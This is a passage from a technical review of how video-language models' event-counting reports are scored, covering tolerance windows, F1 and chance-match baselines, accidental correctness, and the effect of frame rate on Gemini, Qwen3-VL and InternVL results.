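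Suppose a ball hits a wall at 3, 5, 7 and 9 seconds, so the rate is 0.5 Hz and the tolerance is 1.0 second. A model reports hits at 3.2, 4.6, 5.3, 9.4 and 14.0 seconds and answers "four".

| True hit (s) | Reported times within 1.0 s | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.2 | Paired with 3.2 |
| 5.0 | 4.6 and 5.3 | Paired with 5.3, the closer one |
| 7.0 | None | Missed |
| 9.0 | 9.4 | Paired with 9.4 |

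That makes three pairs. The reported times 4.6 and 14.0 have no partner, so both count as invented.

Because the tolerance is half the gap, the windows around neighbouring events touch but don't overlap. A reported time can therefore match only one event, unless it falls exactly halfway between two. In practice, the number of pairs is the number of windows that contain at least one reported time.

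Searching for the largest set of pairs matters more when an evaluator uses a wider, fixed tolerance. For example, the hits might be at 5.0 and 6.0 seconds and the reports at 5.6 and 6.8, with a tolerance of 1.0 second. A program that always joins the closest pair first would match 5.6 with 6.0 and leave 6.8 unmatched. Matching 5.6 with 5.0 and 6.8 with 6.0 gives two pairs. The documentation for mir_eval, a software library for scoring programs that analyse music, describes the same problem in an older contest script, which paired notes greedily. This difference and two others made mir_eval's scores about 1 to 2 percent higher than the script's.

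The half-gap rule can also pair a report with the wrong event. If hits come at 4 Hz and a model reports each one 0.2 seconds late, each report except the last falls 0.05 seconds before the next hit. The program pairs it with that next hit, so every report except the last one matches.

Rounding can have the same effect. Suppose the hits come at 5.7, 6.7 and 7.7 seconds, and a model detects all three but drops the fractions and writes 5, 6 and 7. The tolerance at 1 Hz is 0.5 seconds, so 6 pairs with 5.7 and 7 pairs with 6.7. Both pairs are wrong, and the audit also counts the unmatched 5 as an invented hit and the hit at 7.7 as missed.

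### Four scores from three counts

Let N be the number of true events, M the number of reported events and K the number of pairs. The scores for one video are:

- precision = K/M, the share of reported events that match
- recall = K/N, the share of true events that the report covers
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2K/(M + N)
- reporting ratio = M/N

In the example above, N is 4, M is 5 and K is 3. Precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75, F1 is 6/9, or 0.67, and the reporting ratio is 1.25. If a model reports no times at all, Baskar and colleagues set precision and F1 to zero.

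Baskar and colleagues compute the scores for each video and then average them, so a clip with one event carries as much weight as a clip with twelve. An evaluator could instead pool the counts from all videos and calculate one F1 from the totals, which gives every event equal weight. *Metrics for Polyphonic Sound Event Detection* (2016), a review of how to score programs that find sounds in recordings, warns that a similar choice, between weighting every sound equally and weighting every class of sound equally, can produce very different results. Baskar and colleagues publish the total counts, so readers can compare both methods on their data.

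| Model | F1 averaged over videos | F1 from pooled counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 36.4% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 14.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 11.4% | 15.8% |

Qwen3-VL-8B has the best average F1 of the three Qwen models and by far the worst pooled F1. Its very long lists dominate the pooled total, but each video counts equally in the average, which limits the effect of any single bad list. Baskar and colleagues describe it as the best of the open models on F1, which is true only of the average.

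For a single video, the reporting ratio equals recall divided by precision, but this need not hold for averages across videos. Gemini's average recall divided by its average precision is 0.54, while its average reporting ratio is 0.68. Readers therefore need the counts to check one published score against another.

### Types of error

Baskar and colleagues sort the mistakes into six types. These are their definitions and the totals for Gemini over the 2,160 videos that contain events.

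| Type | Definition | Gemini's total |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | A true event has no matching report | 8,333 of 12,240 true events |
| Invented | A reported event has no matching true event | 2,096 |
| Displaced | A report fits the order of events, but its time is outside the tolerance | 448 |
| Misidentified | The time matches, but the wall, blink phase or new state is wrong | 1,556 |
| Merged | The reply explicitly combines several true events into one | 0 |
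| Wrong accumulation | The report's F1 is at least 0.80, but the final count is wrong | 50 videos |

These types overlap. By the definitions, a displaced report has no partner, so it also counts as an invented event, and the event it refers to also counts as a missed one. An evaluator who adds up the rows would count the same mistake several times.

The misidentified events matter more for the scores. Gemini's 3,907 matched events and 8,333 missed events add up to all 12,240 true events, so the misidentified events must be among the matched ones. About 40 percent of Gemini's matches therefore have the right time but the wrong wall, phase or state. They still count in full towards precision and recall because the matching rule uses only times. If a match also required the right detail, Gemini's pooled F1 would fall from 42.8 percent to about 26 percent.

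Some of these mismatches may not be errors of perception. A list shifted by one event would still match on time but give the wrong wall whenever the ball alternates between left and right. The model may also describe a state in different words from those in the log. But when two in five matched events differ from the log on what happened, a matching time is fairly weak evidence that the model detected that particular event.

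We can infer little about Gemini from the zero for merged events, because Baskar and colleagues use this type only when they have checked by hand that a reply combines several events. If the parser merges two hits because the model gave them the same time, the audit records one of them as missed, not merged.

### How much the tolerance matters

To see how much the scores depend on the pairing rule, Baskar and colleagues rescored Gemini's replies with three fixed tolerances. Final-answer accuracy (21.1 percent) and the reporting ratio (0.68) stayed the same because they don't depend on the pairing.

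| Tolerance | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accidentally correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 75.6% | 41.2% | 47.6% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 s | 67.8% | 35.2% | 41.3% | 6.4% |
| 0.25 s | 49.7% | 21.7% | 27.2% | 14.2% |
| 1/(2F) | 58.0% | 31.2% | 36.4% | 5.7% |

F1 falls by more than 40 percent from the widest tolerance to the narrowest, and the accidental correctness rate rises more than sevenfold, so any report of either number should include the tolerance.

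The 1/(2F) rule gives both a lower F1 and a lower accidental correctness rate than a fixed half-second tolerance. It allows more than half a second only at 0.5 Hz, and less at every rate above 1 Hz. Gemini answered correctly far more often on slow clips, so the looser tolerance probably applies to a large share of its correct answers, while the stricter ones mostly lower the F1 of reports whose answers were wrong anyway.

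It makes sense to vary the tolerance with the rate. At 4 Hz, a fixed tolerance of 1.0 second would let a report match any of eight or nine hits. At 0.5 Hz, a tolerance of 0.25 seconds would mostly test how precisely the model reports times. If a model drops the fractions of a second, its times will be half a second early on average, and only about a quarter of them will match.

The drawback is that matching gets stricter as the event rate rises. A report that is 0.3 seconds late matches at 1.5 Hz but fails at 2 Hz. If F1 falls at higher rates, the model may be detecting fewer events, or its timing errors may be no larger than before but now exceed the tolerance. Also publishing F1 for each rate under one fixed tolerance would help separate these explanations.

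Baskar and colleagues chose their example replies with a tolerance of 1.0 second, even for clips at 1 Hz, where the main rule allows only 0.5 seconds. A reply they show as a perfect match could therefore have fewer matches in the main results.

Audio researchers have used time windows like these for much longer. When scoring programs that detect when musical notes begin, mir_eval allows an error of 0.05 seconds by default. For programs that find sounds such as speech or a beep in a recording, *Metrics for Polyphonic Sound Event Detection* mentions a tolerance of 0.1 seconds in a 2013 contest and 0.25 seconds in work on identifying speakers, where the larger value makes up for imprecise human labels. The review found that the same program scored much better with the larger window, and it recommends choosing the window to suit the application. *Frequency Dynamic Convolutions for Sound Event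 Detection* (2025) still uses a tolerance of 0.2 seconds for the start of a sound.

*Improving Sound Event Detection Metrics* (2020) argues that a fixed window of 0.2 seconds is reasonable for sounds shorter than a second but may be too strict for long ones. It also discusses scores based on how much two intervals overlap. Overlap scores are also common for natural video, where an action can last for many seconds. A wall contact is nearly instantaneous, so the audit compares single times.

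Tolerances that depend on the gap between events also have precedents. mir_eval includes two measures for scoring programs that tap along to music, with tolerances of 20 percent and 17.5 percent of the gap between beats. *A stimulus-dependent spike threshold is an optimal neural coder*, a study of nerve signals, uses the same rule as the audit for recordings from weakly electric fish. It allows a tolerance of up to half a period because the nerve fibres recorded fire at most once per period.

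A tolerance of half the gap is much more lenient than the standards in music. At 0.5 Hz it allows an error of 1 second, which is 20 times the usual 0.05 seconds for the start of a note. A video model that receives one frame per second can't be expected to time an event to within 0.05 seconds, so some leniency is unavoidable, but a wider tolerance also makes it easier to match events by chance.

### How often a blind guess would match

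Each true event has a window that extends 1/(2F) seconds on either side, so the window is 1/F seconds wide. The windows of N events don't overlap, and together they cover N/F seconds. Every clip lasts 24 seconds, so a time picked at random has about an N/(24F) chance of landing in a window.

| True events | Rate | Share of the clip covered by windows |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 Hz | 100% |
| 12 | 1 Hz | 50% |
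| 12 | 4 Hz | 12.5% |
| 3 | 1 Hz | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 Hz | 8.3% |
| 1 | 4 Hz | 1.0% |

With twelve events at 0.5 Hz, every moment of the clip lies within a second of some event. A model could list the times 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 23 seconds without processing the video. Each of the twelve windows would contain exactly one of these times, giving a precision, recall and F1 of 100 percent. Counting the listed times would also give the correct answer, twelve.

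The same list does well on other slow clips. For a clip with N events at 0.5 Hz, it covers every event, so recall is 100 percent and F1 is 2N/(N + 12). That gives 0.91 for ten events and exactly 0.80 for eight, which passes the audit's threshold. A list of twelve random times would do worse, because some of the times would fall in the same window. On the twelve-event clip, it would match about eight events on average, for an F1 of about 0.65.

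At the other extreme, a model is very unlikely to match a single event at 4 Hz by luck. An F1 of 100 percent is therefore strong evidence here that the model detected the event, but the same score is almost no evidence of detection in the twelve-event case.

The calculation assumes that a blind model guesses anywhere in the 24 seconds, but a model that can tell when the movement starts and stops has a much easier task. The windows cover the whole active stretch without gaps at every rate, so any reported time inside it will match unless another report has already been matched to the same event. For five or more events at 2.5 Hz or faster, 70.7 percent of Gemini's reported times matched on average. A model that listed a few scattered times while the ball was moving would do at least as well, so this figure is weak evidence for Baskar and colleagues' interpretation that the events Gemini reported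 were comparatively well supported. The low recall of 18.1 percent is more informative, because a short list can't cover many events even if every time on it matches.

A narrower tolerance would reject some wrong times. With 20 percent of the gap on each side, as in the music measure, the windows would cover 40 percent of the active stretch instead of all of it. But to meet this stricter standard on fast clips, a model would need frames closer together and a clock that shows fractions of a second.

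Researchers who compare nerve signals correct their scores for chance. In *Spike-timing prediction in cortical neurons with active dendrites*, Naud, Bathellier and Gerstner (2014) compared a simulated neuron's firing times with recordings from rat neurons. They estimated the number of chance matches from the two firing rates, subtracted it from the actual number, and rescaled the result so that a perfect prediction still scores 1. For the audit, their estimate of chance matches is M × N/(24F). For a report of six events at 1 Hz with five matches, the estimate is 1.5 and the corrected score is 0.78, compared with an F1 of 0.83. For twelve reports of twelve events at 0.5 Hz, the formula divides zero by zero, which seems right because an evaluator couldn't learn anything about that clip from any list of times.

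An evaluator can also measure chance matches directly. In *Where the Body Keeps the Beat*, Sun, Cheng and Yan (2026) generated music for dance videos and matched the start of each note one-to-one with note starts in the original soundtrack, within 0.05 seconds. They note that chance matches depend on how densely the notes are packed, so a good score doesn't establish that the music fits the dance. On a separate measure of dance and music alignment, the average score for real pairs rose from 0.307 to 0.569 when they tracked five body parts separately, and to 0.661 when they also separated slow motion from fast, partly because there were more movements for a beat to fall near.

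As a control, Sun and colleagues compared each five-second stretch of generated music with 20 sets of beats from unrelated tracks. They reported how much better the music fitted its own track's beats. Music from most of the older systems did not fit its own track's beats detectably better than it fitted those of other tracks.

The same control would work for video. An evaluator could score each report against the logs of other clips with the same number of events and the same rate but a different starting delay, and publish that F1 next to the real one. The difference would show how much of the score depends on the particular video. For twelve events at 0.5 Hz, all ten clips have nearly the same event times, so the two scores would be almost identical, showing that a match is not evidence that the model detected the events in that video.

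A blind list, such as one time every two seconds, would be a useful second baseline and easy to run. CVSSP's *DCASE 2016 Challenge*, a report on a contest in detecting everyday sounds, describes a random program that ignored the recordings but still did relatively well compared with the real detectors. The report cites this as a sign of how hard the task was. Baskar and colleagues publish neither kind of baseline for their reports, so nobody can say how much of Gemini's 36.4 percent is due to chance.

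### Scoring the report and the answer together

Baskar and colleagues combine the two results in two rates, each a share of all videos that contain at least one event. The accidental correctness rate is the share with a right answer but an F1 below 0.80. The reasoning failure rate is the share with a wrong answer but an F1 of 0.80 or more.

The threshold of 0.80 is much stricter for short sequences than for long ones. Suppose a clip has three events, and a model lists all three but gets one time wrong. Two match, so F1 is 4/6, or 0.67, and the report fails. If the model had left out that event instead, F1 would be 4/5, exactly 0.80, and the report would pass. Here is the F1 for a single mistake at different event counts, with all other events matched.

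| True events | One wrong time | One event left out | One event added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

When a model lists the right number of events, a report of up to four events must be perfect to pass the threshold. A report of five, six or eight events can contain one wrong time and still pass, and a report of ten or twelve can contain two. Accidental correctness will therefore look more common in short sequences even if the model makes mistakes at the same rate at every length. In slow clips, Gemini's accidental correctness rate was 15.3 percent for one to three events and 1.8 percent for five or more. Some of that difference probably comes from the threshold, and some from Gemini giving more correct answers on the shorter sequences.

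Because the rate is a share of all videos, a model can also get a low rate by rarely being right. For five or more events at 2.5 Hz or faster, Gemini's rate and its accuracy were both 0.2 percent, so its one correct answer was accidental.

The share of correct answers that had a poor report is usually a more useful measure. The published figures allow only a close estimate of it for Gemini, because accuracy includes each task's ten videos without events and the accidental correctness rate excludes them. The ranges below run from Gemini answering none of those ten correctly to answering all of them correctly.

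| Task | Accuracy | Accidental correctness rate | Share of correct answers that were accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall contacts | 19.6% | 3.9% | 20–21% |
| Blinks | 6.4% | 2.4% | 36–46% |
| State transitions | 37.1% | 10.8% | 29–30% |
| All three | 21.1% | 5.7% | 27–29% |

Of the three tasks, blinks have the lowest accidental correctness rate but the highest share of correct answers that were accidental. Gemini's correct answers were therefore least trustworthy on blinks, although someone who compared only the rates would conclude the opposite.

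By the same conversion, about 9 percent of Gemini's correct answers over all three tasks were accidental with a tolerance of 1.0 second, and between 67 and 71 percent were accidental with a tolerance of 0.25 seconds. Depending on which tolerance they chose, an evaluator could report that nearly all of the correct answers had good support or that most of them had none.

The reasoning failure rate has a different problem, because it can include wrong answers caused by missed events. Baskar and colleagues interpret reasoning failures as mismatches between the list and the final count, and their examples of Gemini listing five or six events and then miscounting them fit that description. But a model that invents no events can reach the required F1 of 0.80 by reporting only two thirds of the true ones. For example, if a model lists eight of twelve events at the right times and answers "eight",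 its F1 is 16/20, or 0.80. The audit records a reasoning failure because the answer is wrong, even though the model counted its own list correctly and only missed four events.

The blind list of twelve times can produce the same result. On a clip with eight events at 0.5 Hz, the list has an F1 of 0.80, and a model that counted its entries would answer "twelve". The audit would classify this as good observation followed by bad reasoning, although the model had observed nothing.

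GPT-5.6 Sol had a reasoning failure rate of 29.7 percent, higher than its accuracy of 21.9 percent, when it was given one frame per second and a prompt that asked for a list of events. On average, 87.5 percent of its reported events matched true events, but they covered only 62.2 percent of the true ones. Many of its reports may have been accurate but incomplete, with a final answer that agreed with the list. The averages don't show how many, but an evaluator with the replies could compare each final answer with the number of events listed. If the two agree, the model counted correctly and the mistake is in the list.

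Gemini's reasoning failure rate was much lower, at 2.3 percent, or 50 videos. Among its reports that passed the audit's threshold, 13 or 14 percent came with a wrong answer.

Some of the published rates can't be right. Every accidentally correct answer is also a correct answer, so the accidental correctness rate can exceed accuracy only because it is calculated over 720 videos per task instead of 730. With an accuracy of 9.0 percent, it could be at most about 9.2 percent. But for InternVL3.5-8B on wall contacts, the published rate is 9.9 percent with the direct prompt, where accuracy is 9.0 percent, and 10.7 percent with the verification prompt, where accuracy is 9.8 percent. Both rates imply about five more accidentally correct videos than there are correct answers.

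The two figures may come from slightly different sets of runs, since Baskar and colleagues' cost table lists 2,203 trials for their main test, which has 2,190 videos. The discrepancy of five videos doesn't change their conclusions, but an evaluator could avoid it by publishing four counts for each model: right and wrong answers with an accepted report, and right and wrong answers without one. Anyone could then calculate both rates and check whether the counts add up to the number of videos.

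## What the checks found as events became more numerous and faster

Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the right count for 21.1 percent of the rendered videos, but its accuracy was well above or below that average in almost every part of the grid. The model was usually right about slow state transitions, even when there were twelve, and almost always wrong about five or more fast events of any kind. Baskar and colleagues draw a boundary around the counts and rates at which the model is reliable.

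### Where Gemini's counts were reliable

A grid cell qualifies as reliable if the model gets at least eight of its ten videos right. The boundary at a given rate is the largest count for which the model is reliable at that count and every smaller positive count.

| Task | 0.5 Hz | 1 Hz | 1.5 Hz | 2 Hz and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State transitions | 12 | 12 | 2 | Usually 1 |
| Wall contacts | 10 | None | None | None |
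| Blinks | None | None | None | None |

Gemini also passed with eight wall contacts at 1 Hz, but this pass does not count under the rule because Gemini had already failed with a single contact at that rate. Excluding it seems right, since a model that is correct half the time would pass about one in 18 of each task's 72 cells by luck. A model that tends to answer "eight" whenever the ball bounces a lot would also pass at eight and fail at lower and higher counts.

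The rule is also demanding, because a model with a true accuracy of exactly 80 percent everywhere would pass all nine positive counts at a given rate only about 3 percent of the time. Gemini passed all nine at two rates on state transitions, so its true accuracy there is probably well above 80 percent.

The averages also combine very uneven results. Gemini counted wall contacts correctly in 143 of 730 videos, and at least 64 of those were among the 80 videos with one to ten contacts at 0.5 Hz. It was right on at most 79 of the other 650 (12 percent), about what it would have scored by always giving the same number.

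Gemini received roughly one frame per second, and the limits on how many transitions it could count reliably fit that spacing well. At 1 Hz, each state lasts a second, so nearly every state appears in a frame. At 1.5 Hz, each state lasts two thirds of a second, about a third of the states fall between frames, and the limit drops from twelve transitions to two. A single transition leaves the new state on screen for the rest of the clip, and Gemini could count one reliably at up to 3 Hz.

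Wall contacts need more frames because one frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. At 0.5 Hz there are two frames between contacts, and at 1 Hz only one. *Your VLM is not good at counting pushups* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar rule of at least two frames per repetition for exercise videos. A blink can be over before the next frame, however slow the sequence, which may explain why blinks have no reliable region.

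Baskar and colleagues are more cautious. They say the results are consistent with lasting changes being easier to report, but the three tasks also look different from one another, and that could matter as well. Frame spacing can't be the whole story either, since Gemini fell below the target at twelve wall contacts at 0.5 Hz, where the frames were no further apart than for ten. (They tested denser frames separately.)

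### The reports by task

Gemini's reports put the three tasks in the same order as its final answers.

| Task | Accuracy | Reporting ratio | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State transitions | 37.1% | 0.74 | 72.5% | 48.1% | 53.9% |
| Wall contacts | 19.6% | 0.71 | 59.2% | 31.5% | 36.6% |
| Blinks | 6.4% | 0.60 | 42.2% | 13.8% | 18.6% |

Scoring only the final answers would have been enough to rank the tasks, but not to compare the models. With the same prompt and one frame per second, GPT-5.6 Sol's counts were about as accurate as Gemini's (21.9 percent against 21.1), but its reports had an F1 of 63.9 percent against Gemini's 36.4. Part of that gap may come from the input format, because GPT-5.6 Sol received separate still images while Gemini received a video.

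### From too many reported events to too few

Baskar and colleagues also divide the grid into four regions by count and rate. Clips with four events belong to none of them.

| Events | Rate | Accuracy | Reporting ratio | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accidentally correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.5–2 Hz | 47.7% | 1.19 | 50.2% | 45.6% | 45.5% | 15.3% |
| 5–12 | 0.5–2 Hz | 29.2% | 0.57 | 72.7% | 46.1% | 51.8% | 1.8% |
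| 1–3 | 2.5–4 Hz | 17.2% | 1.12 | 21.7% | 12.4% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| 5–12 | 2.5–4 Hz | 0.2% | 0.28 | 70.7% | 18.1% | 27.7% | 0.2% |

On short, slow clips, Gemini reported 1.19 events for every true one but missed 54% of the true events. Subtracting recall from the reporting ratio gives 0.73 unmatched reports per true event. Because unmatched reports and missed events were both common, they could cancel each other out. About a third of the correct answers on these clips came with a report that failed the audit.

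On long, slow clips, unmatched reports fell to 0.11 per true event, while the share of missed events stayed at 0.54. With so few unmatched reports to offset the missed events, a wrong list rarely led to the right total, and only about 11 of the 175 correct answers had a failed report. So at slow rates, Gemini omitted about half the events on both short and long clips, but added fewer wrong ones on the long clips.

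Some of this comes from the matching rule, since a mistimed report is more likely to match a neighbouring event in a long sequence. But the rule doesn't affect the reporting ratio, which fell from 1.19 to 0.57, so Gemini did list fewer events relative to the number that occurred.

The omissions were worst on long, fast clips, where Gemini listed only 28 percent as many events as occurred, though a clock limited to whole seconds could produce a similar ratio. Always answering "five" would have scored 20 percent on these clips, while Gemini scored 0.2 percent, so its answers can't have been random guesses from the right range and were presumably too low. An evaluator could check this from the final counts alone by recording whether each wrong answer was above or below the true number.

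Final answers alone are most misleading for the short, fast clips. Gemini correctly counted the one to three events in 17.2 percent of these clips, but about 51 of its 62 correct answers had a failed report. Always answering "two" would have scored 33 percent. The reported times did not support those 51 answers, but the audit can't establish what Gemini detected, because a time in whole seconds will usually miss the narrow tolerance at these rates.

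The final counts would also have hidden a small group of errors on the long, slow clips. In about 27 of the 425 wrong answers, Gemini's report passed the audit's threshold but the total was still wrong. These cases show that such errors occur, but better addition wouldn't have corrected most of the other wrong answers, because their lists of events were too poor.

### Larger models of the same family

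Baskar and colleagues ran the same three tasks on two families of open-weight models, each in three sizes. The number in a model's name is its parameter count in billions, and the last column gives the largest boundary across all rates and tasks.

| Model | Frames per clip | Wall contacts | Blinks | State transitions | Largest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | About 24 | 19.6% | 6.4% | 37.1% | 12 |
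| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48 | 12.4% | 10.9% | 26.6% | 2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48 | 15.5% | 13.2% | 26.2% | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 48 | 19.2% | 12.0% | 26.4% | 1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 16 | 9.0% | 11.2% | 26.2% | 3 |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 16 | 9.2% | 10.4% | 24.5% | 3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 16 | 12.8% | 9.9% | 32.0% | 6 |

All six open models beat Gemini on blinks, but their scores are all within about two points of the 11 percent that a model would get by always giving the same positive number. Only the state transition results are good evidence that every one of these models can count at all.

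Size made little difference to the accuracy of the Qwen3-VL models. The largest was better at wall contacts than the smallest, but all three scored about 26 percent on state transitions, where their accuracy fell sharply above four events even at the slowest rate. The models range from 8 to 235 billion parameters, but the largest uses only about 22 billion for each piece of text or image it processes, so they differ less in computation than in total size.

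InternVL3.5-38B did better than the smaller models in its family. Its boundary of six means it passed at six counts in a row, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Boundaries of one, two and three are harder to tell apart, because each is the best result from 24 combinations of task and rate, and a mediocre model will usually do well by chance in at least one of them.

The number of frames doesn't explain the differences between model families. Qwen3-VL received three times as many frames as InternVL3.5 but did no better on state transitions. It received twice as many as Gemini and did much worse.

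### What survived of the workshop claim

Baskar and colleagues had made a stronger claim in an earlier abstract for a workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In that abstract, subtitled "Why Scaling Doesn't Solve Simple Temporal Counting", they reported that leading video-language models collapse above about four events, even at 0.5 to 1 Hz, and that models from 8 to 235 billion parameters have "nearly identical capability boundaries".

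The August 2026 results contradict the first part as a general statement. Gemini reliably counted twelve state transitions at both of those rates, and ten wall contacts at the slower one. Qwen3-VL's counts of state transitions still collapsed above four. Gemini's failure on blinks is a different problem because it starts with the first blink.

The claim about scale also holds for Qwen3-VL, but less clearly for InternVL3.5, whose largest model doubled the boundary. Gemini's result can't confirm or refute the claim because Google hasn't published the model's size, but it shows that four events is not a general limit for video-language models.

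According to the abstract, the errors also came partly from models merging separate events. The August audit's count of mergers was zero, but it included only mergers confirmed by hand, so the audit neither supports nor rules out this explanation.

### Exercise videos, scored on answers alone

To see whether the pattern holds outside rendered scenes, Baskar and colleagues used about 150 clips from RepCount, a collection of exercise videos, with three prompts for each clip. Most of the correct answers came from clips with fewer than four repetitions. Few clips had more than six repetitions, and accuracy on those was often zero. None of the prompts gave reliable counts for longer sequences.

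This is fairly weak support, because the clips vary in speed, length and camera movement as well as in count, and the check scored only the final answers. One of the prompts asked for the approximate time of each repetition, and RepCount includes human-marked start and end times, so a rough trace audit of those replies looks feasible even without a program-made log.

Other tests on exercise videos suggest that the low limit is less general. Li and colleagues tested models on 446 clips with an average of 17 repetitions. Gemini 3 Flash, an older model than the one in the audit, gave the exact count for 42.1 percent of the clips. Li and colleagues supplied up to five frames per second, which may explain much of the difference. Their Qwen3-VL results agree better with the August findings. The standard versions, from 4 to 235 billion parameters, scored between 7.2 and 11.8 percent, and always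 answering "ten" would have scored 9.9 percent.

In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) separated the number of repetitions from the number of frames more carefully. They cut RepCount videos into clips with exactly 1 to 20 repetitions. With 16 frames per clip, Qwen3-VL-8B came within one of the true count for 62.9 percent of clips with up to six repetitions, but only 4.9 percent of clips with 14 or more. ESCounts, a dedicated repetition counter, reached 65.6 percent on the longer sequences, so the repetitions in them can be counted.

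The researchers then held the number of frames per repetition at eight. Qwen3-VL-8B's average error still rose from 2.9 at five repetitions to 7.9 at twenty, and they conclude that sparse frames don't explain the collapse. That is true of the absolute error, but the error fell from 59 to 39 percent of the true count. Although an exact count gets harder as the total grows, these figures don't show that the model miscounted a larger proportion of the repetitions.

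Khoshnoodi and Bargal also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the count from the model's internal activations. On real clips with 14 or more repetitions, the probe came within one of the true count 39.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.7 percent for the model's own answers. If this result is right, an event missing from a reply may still have left a trace in the activations, so "missed" in an audit should mean only that the model didn't report it.

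I would not rely on the probe's most striking result. On synthetic clips, it came within one of the correct count for over 90 percent of the high counts, but sixteen frames can't show 20 separate flashes and the gaps between them. The probe must have used something else, perhaps the pattern each count leaves in evenly spaced frames. *Counting Events, Not Seeing Them* (Qian, 2026), a small study of objects crossing the screen, reports a more modest result. A probe correctly classified whether the object was visible in a two-second window 93 percent of the time, but it predicted the total number of crossings only slightly better than clip length did.

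### Newer models

All the models in the August audit predate Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and there seems to be no published trace audit of either. The nearest evidence on counting comes from *VideoACE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested several models on 1,000 four-option questions about fast actions. At one frame per second, Gemini 4 Argon answered 80.8 percent correctly, compared with 65.6 percent for Gemini 3.6 Flash. On the 84 counting questions, they scored 42.9 and 36.9 percent, a difference of only five questions. Gemini 4 Argon also wrote the questions, which people then reviewed, so even the larger gap may overstate its advantage.

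When the models could request closer views of the video, counting accuracy rose to 69.0 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and 75.0 percent for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The 2026 models can evidently count many fast actions if they get the right frames. However, these scores measure only the models' answers. The slight lead of the older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, could easily be due to chance.

*OmniCompass* (2026) comes closer to an audit because it scores the times a model gives for events as well as its answers. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 66 to 69 percent of the questions correctly. The time intervals it gave overlapped the true ones by only about 31 percent on average, measured as the shared length divided by the total length the two intervals cover. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 69 percent on answers and 27 to 31 percent on overlap, so GPT-6 Astra had improved little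 on either. Because both scores are averages, they can't be used to work out how many of the correct answers came with the wrong times.

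## Changing the frames the model sees

Twelve wall contacts at 4 Hz span 2.75 seconds. A model that receives one frame per second gets at most three frames in that time, so at least nine of the contacts have no frame of their own. If the model leaves out any of these, the audit still counts them as missed.

A low score on this clip could mean that the frames held too little evidence, or that the model received the evidence but failed to keep track of it. An evaluator can try to separate the two by changing the frames while keeping the video, question and scoring the same. If more frames bring more correct answers, missing frames were part of the problem. If the model still miscounts when given a picture of every contact, something goes wrong in how it processes the pictures. Baskar and colleagues tried both changes on the clips from their main test.

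### How many frames are enough

*Data collection from highways* (2026) describes the same problem in software that counts vehicles as they cross a narrow band of the camera image. At five frames per second, the error stayed near 40 percent at every image resolution, because a vehicle could be before the band in one frame and past it in the next. The lowest safe frame rate is the vehicle's speed across the image, in pixels per second, divided by the width of the band in pixels. Below that rate, a better detector can't help, though people often blame the detector for the undercount.

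Li and colleagues' rule of two frames per repetition is a reasonable minimum for the bouncing ball. In their benchmark of exercise videos, *PushupBench* (2026), raising the rate from one to five frames per second (FPS) improved the fit between predicted and true counts from an R² of 0.61 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect. Under the two-frame rule, 4 FPS is enough for contacts at up to 2 Hz, but the faster half of the grid needs 5 to 8 FPS, so a failure on those clips at 4 FPS may still come from missing frames.

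Extra frames help some models much more than others. *Moment-Video* (2026) tests models on events that last only a moment. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 26.9 percent at 1 FPS to 38.3 percent at 5 FPS, then fell to 36.6 percent at 16 FPS. Qwen3.5-27B gained less than two percentage points over the whole range.

Two annotators also checked whether the frames supplied at 8 FPS contained enough evidence to answer 300 of the questions. They judged the frames sufficient for 278 to 291 questions, depending on the open-weight model, yet the models answered only 21.2 to 31.6 percent of those correctly. The annotators could see the reference answer, which makes evidence easier to find, so fewer questions may have been answerable. But the number would have to be far lower for missing frames to explain most of the errors.

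### Better counts, worse reports

These are the results for Gemini 3.6 Flash on the 730 wall-contact videos. Native video is the video file Gemini received in the main test. In the other two conditions, it received separate still images, either four per second or three around each true contact.

| Input | Correct answers | Accuracy | Reporting ratio | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accidentally correct |
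|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native video | 143 | 19.6% | 0.71 | 59.2% | 31.5% | 36.6% | 3.9% |
| 4 FPS | 214 | 29.3% | 0.72 | 4.7% | 3.3% | 3.7% | 28.3% |
| Three frames per contact | 501 | 68.6% | 1.07 | 10.0% | 9.8% | 9.7% | 68.3% |

The gain at 4 FPS is too large to be luck, since the 95 percent intervals for the two accuracies don't overlap (16.9 to 22.6 and 26.1 to 32.7 percent). It came mostly from clips with few contacts. At 10 FPS, Gemini could reliably count a single contact at every rate up to 4 Hz, compared with only 0.5 Hz for native video. No frame rate gave it a stable region at high counts.

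The counts improved, but F1 fell to a tenth of its former value. Baskar and colleagues conclude that extra frames can raise the final score without the model recovering the events faithfully. In their abstract they put this more strongly, saying that the reported sequence agrees with the truth "only 3.7% of the time". That figure is an average F1, not the share of reports that agree with the truth. A few perfect reports or a larger number of partly correct ones could produce the same average.

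The published rates allow a rough estimate of how many reports passed the audit's threshold of 0.80. At 4 FPS, about 204 of the 214 correct answers came with a failed report. The other ten could all be for videos without contacts, which have no report to score. About three wrong answers came with a passing report. So roughly 3 to 13 reports passed, or at most 1.8 percent.

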